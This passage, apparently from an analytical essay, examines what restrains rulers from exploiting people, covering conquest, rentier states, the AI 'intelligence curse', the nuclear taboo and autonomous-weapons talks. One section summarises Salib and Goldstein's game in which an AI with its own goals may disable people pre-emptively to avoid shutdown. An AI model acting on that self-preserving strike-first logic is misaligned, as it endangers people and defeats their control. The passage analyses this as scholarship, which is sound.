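The shares are somewhat too high, because official GDP leaves out a large black market. After adjusting for inflation, the total came to 111 per cent of France's 1939 output. By one estimate that Occhino and colleagues cite, the sum Germany took from all the countries it occupied equalled 40 per cent of its domestic tax revenue, and 42 per cent of that sum came from France. The French share therefore equalled about a sixth of Germany's domestic tax revenue.

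Germany told the French government at Vichy what to pay, and Vichy raised the funds by taxing, borrowing and printing money. French leaders chose an orderly transfer over a violent one, which kept the cost of collection low. This comes closer to rule by threat than anything in the history of nuclear weapons, although German troops were already in France and Germany was holding about a million French prisoners of war.

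It was also hard to sustain. The French economy shrank, and the payments required cutting consumption by 16 per cent for twenty years. The researchers concluded that this was probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact", according to the Wilson Quarterly (2008).

Liberman's other cases are weaker. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, points out a selection effect: invaders tend to conquer countries that resist weakly, and those countries are also easier to exploit afterwards. Germany, for example, never had to extract money from Britain, which might have been much harder to exploit than France.

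The only post-war case is the Soviet empire, and most researchers think it lost money. Brooks cites an estimate that it cost up to 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980, nearly two-thirds of it in Eastern Europe. In 1988 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, was shocked to read that subsidies to the Eastern European allies came to $17 billion a year. Liberman argues that the allies' spending on their own armies more than repaid the subsidies, but those armies might not have fought for Moscow.

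Liberman also deliberately leaves out the costs of the war and of other countries' reactions, and accepts that conquest usually does not pay once we include them. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* stresses these costs. Japan's expansion led to war with a far stronger United States, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe led to NATO and an expensive arms race. A state with a monopoly on a decisive weapon might avoid most of these costs, so Liberman's evidence is more worrying for such a monopoly than for ordinary wars.

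### When the wealth is in people's heads

Brooks agrees with Liberman that popular resistance is not a reliable safeguard, but thinks conquest has become less profitable in the most advanced countries, partly because a growing share of their wealth is their people's knowledge. An occupier can ship home grain and machines, but many machines are of little use without the workers who know how to run them. It can close the borders to keep people in, but the most skilled are often the first to get out.

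Advanced economies also depend on investors taking risks. Investors will not fund a risky invention if the government may seize the profits, and no elections or courts would stop a foreign conqueror from doing that. The conqueror could invest its own money, but then it would have less to invest at home. Brooks also expects tighter control from above to reduce the number of new ideas.

Companies also now spread production across many countries. By 1992 the worldwide sales of multinational companies were about $7 trillion, compared with $3 trillion of trade between unrelated firms. In his later book *Producing Security*, Brooks argues that the way these companies organise production now ties economies together more than trade does. An invader that captures a factory may find that its parts come from one country and its designs from another.

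Brooks does not think any of these arguments is decisive alone, and he limits them to the richest countries. They give a government little reason to spare a poor neighbour that has copper or oil, because an army can capture and guard those resources.

Advanced AI might also remove these restraints in rich countries. If most of a country's wealth came from data centres and robot factories, an occupier would no longer need the loyalty or inventiveness of its people. The machines would not emigrate, and they would work as well as before if the occupier gained full control of them. The defenders could try to prevent this by building in locks or destroying the chips. A potential attacker might also have less reason to invade, since it could steal a copy of an AI model without taking any land. But it would also lose less by ruining trade, because its own machines could make most of what it used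 to import. It would still want minerals, energy and land, which conquerors have always been good at seizing.

### The bandit who stays

Most rulers take much more from their own subjects than they earn from foreign trade. In 1993 the American economist Mancur Olson explained why even a selfish ruler might treat those subjects tolerably. He compared roving bandits with stationary ones. A roving bandit steals everything he can carry, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit settles in one place and keeps other bandits out. He steals only part of what people produce, through taxation, because they will stop producing if they expect to lose it all.

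Suppose people produce 100 when there is no tax, and 1 less for every percentage point of tax. A ruler who takes 90 per cent gets 9, because output falls to 10. He gets the most, 25, by taking 50 per cent. He will also pay for anything that raises his tax revenue by more than it costs. If he spends 10 on schools that add 30 to output, he collects 15 in extra tax and gains 5. Olson thought a majority in a democracy would demand less tax than this ruler, because its members also earn their living in the economy they tax.

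The argument works only if the ruler expects to stay. If he thinks he will lose power in a year, he gains by seizing any property worth more than a year's tax on it. Brooks applies this to conquest because a foreign invader often resembles a roving bandit.

Olson's settled ruler has a reason not to bomb his own tax base and to keep most of his workers alive and productive. But a ruler who needs people's work can still treat them cruelly, and he may think they work well enough without freedom. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. Stalin's government built schools and factories, but it also took so much grain in 1932 and 1933 that millions of people starved.

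### What oil does to governments

Some governments do not need their people's work. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource, usually oil, that a few workers and foreign companies can extract. If the ruler in the example gets 200 from oil and 25 from taxes, he loses little by neglecting the schools.

Oil has provided most of the Nigerian government's revenue since the 1970s, and soldiers ruled for most of the time between 1966 and 1999. Whoever held the capital controlled the oil money. In 1995 the military government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, who had led protests against oil pollution in the Niger Delta. The government needed the Delta's oil much more than it needed the farmers and fishermen who lived there. But the first coup came before oil dominated the budget, so oil doesn't fully explain military rule.

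Norway found oil in 1969 and remained one of the freest countries in the world. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about AI, note that its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who advises caution about copying Norway's example. When it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press.

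Research supports the idea that the order matters. According to Drago and Laine, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The wider evidence is less settled. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on resources had not made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over the oil from foreign companies and began keeping most of the profit. If they are right, oil makes rulers less dependent on their people only when the money goes to the government.

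Autocracies also differ from each other. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same ruler throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 children in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

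Drago and Laine rely on a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion and spent heavily to win people over. A ruler may therefore look after people he does not need if he fears them.

### When machines do the work

Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to put every government in the position of an oil state, which they call the intelligence curse. Companies would replace their workers with AI, starting with new graduates and moving up to senior staff. Governments would live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. In Olson's example, spending 10 on schools was worthwhile because it added 30 to output. If machines did most of the work and the same schools added only 4, the ruler would spend 10 and collect only 2 in taxes, a net loss of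 8.

A government that depends on its population's work for income loses income if it turns its army on them. An oil state loses much less, because the wells keep producing, and a state that got its income from data centres might lose even less. This is a reason to doubt the informal argument that AI will be safe in the hands of democratic governments because their armies and nuclear weapons have been.

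Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to educate people for when it does, but AI keeps improving. An oil state still needs soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. It also needs customers, which for now are mostly companies and governments in countries where people work. An AI economy could need far fewer human customers, because the owners of mines, power stations and data centres could trade with each other. The threat of revolt that helped the people of Oman would also be weaker against a government with automated surveillance and drones.

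Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. If so, a government would lose little by taking those rights back once it no longer needed these people.

They distinguish two degrees of gradual disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay rich but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is booming. The milder one would be hard to notice, because growth, crime figures and public services might all be improving.

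*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and notes that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is a weakness, because if AI remained poor at some essential tasks for decades, the people who did those tasks would keep their bargaining power, and voters would have time to react.

Pensions are another difficulty for the strong version of the argument. Rich democracies spend more on retired people than on almost anything else, even though most retirees will never work again. They do this partly because retirees vote. Drago and Laine accept that people matter to the powerful both because they bring in money and because they can affect who holds power. AI that did most of the work would remove the first reason but not automatically the second.

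### What labour's share of income can tell us

If people were losing their economic importance, we might expect workers' share of national income to shrink. Kulveit and colleagues write that this share has stayed around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, but on most measures it has drifted down since about 2000. Employees' pay and benefits, which exclude self-employed earnings, now come to about half. This decline could be read as an early sign of the intelligence curse.

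The figure cannot show that. The decline began long before AI could do much office work, and economists also blame competition from imports, weaker unions and the market power of large companies. Workers can also grow richer while their share falls. They would receive 60 from a 60 per cent share of an economy of 100, but 120 from a 40 per cent share of an economy of 300.

A steady labour share would not be reassuring either. If a product needs ten steps and machines take over nine, the people who do the tenth may be paid very well until machines can do that too. Labour's share could stay steady for years and then fall quickly. It also counts a chief executive's salary the same way as a cleaner's wages. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from both labour and ordinary capital, which would help with some of these problems.

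Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They say the curse will be taking hold when other countries' budgets look like these. This measure is closer to Olson's argument, because it shows whom a government depends on. But Norway and Congo depend on resources about equally and treat their people very differently, so the measure would show that a government was tempted, not whether it had given in.

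### Would people still have something to sell?

Many economists would answer that people can always find work because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI is better at both, but it writes 10 fewer reports for each meal it cooks, while the person writes only one fewer. Both sides gain if they trade at 5 reports a meal, because the person gets 5 reports for an hour's cooking instead of writing one, and the AI's owner gets a meal for 5 reports instead of 10.

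This is correct, but it does not guarantee a living wage. In the example, a person cooks a tenth as fast as the AI. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for $1 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour. People keep their value only if AI or the hardware it runs on is scarce. Drago and Laine cite the economist Matthew Barnett, who adds that people have a minimum cost because they need food, while AI systems can become cheaper every year. They also reproduce a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over the last tasks. In another version, machines still cannot do some tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover.

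Some customers may always want a human nurse or teacher. Drago and Laine reply that parents' wishes will not matter if nobody has a reason to fund the school. That goes too far for a democracy, where parents can vote for the funding, but an uninterested dictator might leave the school unfunded.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems that have their own goals the right to own property, make contracts and sue. They want the gains from trade to prevent conflict between these systems and people. Without these rights, they think each side would have a reason to strike first, people by switching the AI off and the AI by disabling people. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, giving the people's result first.

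| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking is better whatever the other side does, because it yields 5 instead of 3 against a side that keeps the peace, and 1 instead of 0 against a side that attacks. Suppose enforceable contracts allow the two sides to trade, which adds 4 to each side's result if both keep the peace. Each side then gets 7 from mutual peace and only 5 from attacking a peaceful partner. A side that expects an attack should still attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

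Like comparative advantage, the proposal protects people only while they have something worth buying. It also conflicts with Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion to restrict AI ownership of assets so that wealth stays with people. And it would do little to restrain a ruler whose AI obeys him. If AI workers were free to refuse or leave, the ruler would again depend on willing workers, but he would have a reason to please the AIs rather than the citizens.

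### Would generosity be cheap?

A more optimistic reply is that rulers will look after people because doing so will cost almost nothing. If AI made the economy fifty times larger, a government could give everyone today's average income for 2 per cent of output. Most people care at least slightly about others, so perhaps only a few of those in control would have to insist on sharing this much.

Drago and Laine worry that a country that spent money on its people would fall behind one that did not. The disadvantage would be small if the spending took only 2 per cent of output. Suppose two economies invest everything they produce and grow by 30 per cent a year, and one then starts spending 2 per cent of its output on its people. Its growth would fall to about 29.4 per cent, and after twenty years its rival would be only about 10 per cent larger. The danger would be greater earlier, when the economy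 had merely doubled, because the same amount of support would take half of all output just as millions of people were losing their jobs.

A government that can easily afford to support its citizens may still choose not to. Equatorial Guinea had about as much resource income per person as Oman and could have afforded the same clinics. Kulveit and colleagues add that payments from the state could weaken citizens further. Governments now depend on their citizens for taxes, but if citizens came to depend on government payments, the government could threaten to stop paying.

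Since 1982, Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The dividend's only remaining protection was residents' ability to punish whoever reduced it. Angry Alaskans could still campaign against the governor, and he dropped his re-election bid in 2018.

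This is why building institutions beforehand seems the most promising reply. A Norwegian politician who wanted to keep the oil money for himself would need thousands of people to break the law with him, and each of them would expect to go to prison if the others refused. Many would also not want to live in a dictatorship. Countries that already have honest courts and competitive elections when AI arrives may be able to keep them in the same way. Drago and Laine think escaping the intelligence curse probably requires democracy, and they want governments to strengthen it and spread AI widely while people still have economic power.

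But Norway has always depended on its people's work. About 70 per cent of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its army, its ministries and even its oil platforms. Its success shows that a democracy can resist the large temptation of oil wealth while it still depends on its citizens.

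## How much of the restraint is moral?

A ruler with an obedient army, no need for workers and nobody to fear might still hold back because he thought an attack would be wrong, or because he knew others would think so. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) argues that this is partly why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The taboo is a belief about what is right. Decades without a nuclear attack would not prove that it exists, because leaders might never have had a good enough reason to attack.

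### How the taboo formed

In 1945 most officials who knew about the bomb assumed they would use it as soon as it was ready. After the war, 80 per cent of Americans told pollsters they approved of its use.

Many American leaders then expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary, as most new weapons do. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) credits a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons with preventing this, despite long opposition from the US government. The nuclear stalemate between the superpowers contributed only from the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to emerge.

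Two moral views competed. The traditional view among soldiers was that the morality of a weapon depends only on how people use it. On this view, a small nuclear shell fired at a warship is no worse than an ordinary shell that does the same damage. The other view was that nobody should use a nuclear weapon of any size for any purpose. The second view won and gave people a clear rule, but Tannenwald stresses that they had to create that rule and then defend it as engineers built smaller, less destructive weapons.

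The taboo is only partly written into law. In 1996 the World Court advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. A treaty that bans the weapons entirely took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### What officials said in private

Moral and practical reasons usually both favor restraint, so Tannenwald looked for evidence that would distinguish them. If only practical reasons mattered, records of secret meetings should show officials discussing targets, the supply of bombs and the risk of a wider war. If there was a taboo, the records should also show them mentioning it, either because allies would be outraged or because the attack would be wrong. She examined four wars in which the United States had little or no nuclear retaliation to fear: Japan, Korea, Vietnam and the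 Gulf.

The Joint Chiefs had serious practical objections to using the atomic bomb in Korea. They wanted to save a small stockpile for Europe, saw few good targets, and worried that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But a State Department official warned in November 1950 that the world regarded the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning" and would react much worse to it than to conventional bombs that achieved the same result. Later the air force dropped its largest conventional bomb on a dam on the Yalu River and did almost no damage. The air force chief reported that only nuclear weapons would destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use them.

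President Eisenhower's discussions in 1953 are better evidence, because he had no moral objection to using nuclear weapons. He thought they would be a cheaper way to end the Korean War, and by then the United States had nearly 1,200 of them. He told the National Security Council that the "tabu" on using them "would have to be destroyed". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, admitted that they could not use one given world opinion at the time. Neither man had a reason to invent a constraint he resented, whereas officials writing memoirs may give themselves noble motives. But the constraint was not very strong, since in May the council approved a plan to attack China, partly with atomic weapons, if peace talks failed. The Chinese agreed to terms a few weeks later.

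The United States lost the war in Vietnam without using any of its thousands of nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, later said that small ones could have destroyed ports, bridges and supply lines, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. Officials feared that a nuclear attack would bring China into the war. But that fear does not easily explain how State Department planners reacted to a 1965 briefing by Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation. He described imaginary weapons in which a nuclear explosion would only propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives at the enemy. In one version, the explosion would take place in the United States. By his account, the planners opposed them all. They objected to the nuclear explosion itself, regardless of the damage it did in Vietnam.

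President Nixon seems to have had fewer scruples. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger and a few associates drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. He had bombed Cambodia in secret, and Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have refrained from using small nuclear weapons if he could have kept that secret too.

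Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush decided that he would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons. This is weaker evidence of a taboo, because the United States had ample conventional forces. Tannenwald replies that it had developed those forces partly because it saw nuclear weapons as unacceptable. She may be right, but her argument makes the theory hard to test, since almost any practical reason for restraint could then be a hidden effect of the taboo.

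### Conscience or reputation?

The political scientist T. V. Paul puts more weight on self-interest. In *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation* (1995), he used the word "taboo" when discussing why states without nuclear weapons had attacked states that had them, but in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) he preferred to call non-use a tradition. In his account, leaders know that a nuclear attack would have horrifying effects and ruin their country's reputation, and the longer restraint lasts, the more a country would lose by being the first to break the tradition. Nuclear-armed states still keep plans for using the weapons first, which suggests they don't consider first use unthinkable.

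A leader who thinks an attack is wrong and one who fears for his reputation will both hold back if others would find out and condemn it. If the attack could be kept secret, or others would forgive it, only the first would still hold back. Tannenwald's evidence suggests that Truman and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, had moral objections of their own, while Eisenhower and Nixon worried mainly about other people's. The difference has mattered little so far because nobody can hide a nuclear explosion. It would matter much more for a cyberattack or an influence operation that a government could plausibly deny.

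Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats are hard to believe because an attacker would face a backlash. That backlash also rests on moral objections. In the roundtable by Trager and colleagues, Tannenwald points out that an attacker would face it because other people think a nuclear attack is illegitimate. That belief could fade, since people who have come to see nuclear weapons as barbaric can later change their minds, as Craig notes in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*.

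### What would the public accept?

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether ordinary Americans share the taboo. They asked respondents to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, and to choose between a conventional and a nuclear attack on it. Both attacks would kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90 per cent chance of success, but the conventional attack's chance varied between groups.

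Sagan and Valentino used a scenario closer to the decision to bomb Hiroshima in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In it, Iran has sunk an American aircraft carrier, and the United States has invaded but its advance has stalled. The president can push on to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, its second-largest city.

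| Experiment | What respondents read | Preferred the nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Syria | Conventional attack equally likely to succeed (90%) | About 19% |
| Syria | Conventional attack half as likely to succeed (45%) | About 51% |
| Iran | Bomb would kill 100,000 civilians | About 56% |
| Iran | Bomb would kill 2 million civilians | About 48% |

In the Syrian case, most people avoided the nuclear weapon when it offered no advantage, but about half chose it when it was twice as likely to work. Press and his colleagues conclude that the public has a weak aversion and no real taboo. Those who opposed the nuclear attack seemed to worry mainly that it would set a precedent for nuclear attacks on the United States or its allies. This worry is closer to Paul's tradition than to Tannenwald's taboo. Still, the public was not indifferent, since about half would have accepted a much greater risk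 of a terrorist bomb to avoid using a nuclear weapon.

More disturbingly, nearly half of respondents preferred killing 2 million Iranian civilians, which is 100 for every American soldier they expected to save. About 60 per cent said they would approve if the president did it.

Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) and found little sign of a firm taboo in any of them. But when Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment for *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), support for the bombing fell among people who had first considered whether it was right or lawful to target civilians.

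Survey respondents decide in a few minutes and do not have to face angry allies or live with the result. Leaders have usually been more cautious. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied 26 war games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972, and reported that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none.

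Public opinion restrained Nixon, but the protesters he faced wanted to end the Vietnam War. The surveys suggest that voters would do much less to restrain a president who promised to win a war and save American soldiers. Restraint would then depend on the president and a few advisers. The 2026 war with Iran did not test this, because the president did not have to choose between a nuclear attack and a march on Tehran that would kill many American soldiers.

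### Is there a similar norm for AI?

AI coercion comes in degrees, whereas a nuclear weapon either explodes or doesn't. A program might at first suggest targets to an officer who checks each one carefully. Later the officer might approve hundreds a day, and eventually the program might attack by itself whenever the radio link fails. It is hard to say which of these steps crosses a moral line.

AI has also had no event like Hiroshima, which showed people in one day what an atomic bomb could do to a city. The International Committee of the Red Cross reports in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that autonomous weapons are already in use and spreading fast. Nuclear attacks have become harder to justify with each year that passes without one, but armies' continued use of autonomous weapons may make those weapons seem more normal.

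The nuclear taboo might make AI coercion easier to accept. Tannenwald notes that when people single out one kind of weapon as unacceptable, they may judge others less harshly. Truman would not use nuclear weapons on the Yalu dam, but in June 1952 American aircraft bombed the river's power plants with conventional ones. A government that used AI to shut down a neighbour's power grid for a month could point out that it had not bombed anyone. Even a well-established norm can fail, as the norm against chemical weapons did when Iraq used poison gas on the Kurds.

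Moral objections to autonomous weapons also seem to weaken when the weapons are useful. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz reported two experiments in which Americans became more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries were doing so.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

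Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Fox News reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called machines that can kill without human control "morally repugnant" and wanted a binding treaty by 2026.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group settled on the elements of a possible agreement. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said these include a description of the weapons, some prohibitions, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. Austria complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

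An earlier draft by the expert group, the *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), gives a good idea of the prohibitions. It would have banned attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons and barred states from making or buying autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. But attacking civilians is already illegal with any weapon, so the draft mostly reflected the soldiers' traditional view that what matters is how people use a weapon. An ICRC working paper (2026) came closer to the view that prevailed for nuclear weapons. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly, which would create a much clearer line.

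The member states met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented negotiations. Russia argued that existing law was enough, and the United States preferred voluntary rules. The conference instead gave the experts until the end of 2028 to draft an agreement and left open whether it would be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

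A norm can form despite opposition from the great powers, as the nuclear taboo did despite American resistance. But even a binding treaty based on these elements would cover only a small part of AI coercion. The talks concern weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, so a treaty would probably not cover a system that chose targets for an officer to approve. It would also not cover surveillance, influence operations or most cyberattacks.

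It might not protect a government's own citizens either. The convention covers civil wars but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless a new agreement had a wider scope, a government that sent armed drones against a demonstration in its own capital might violate human rights law but would not break the treaty.
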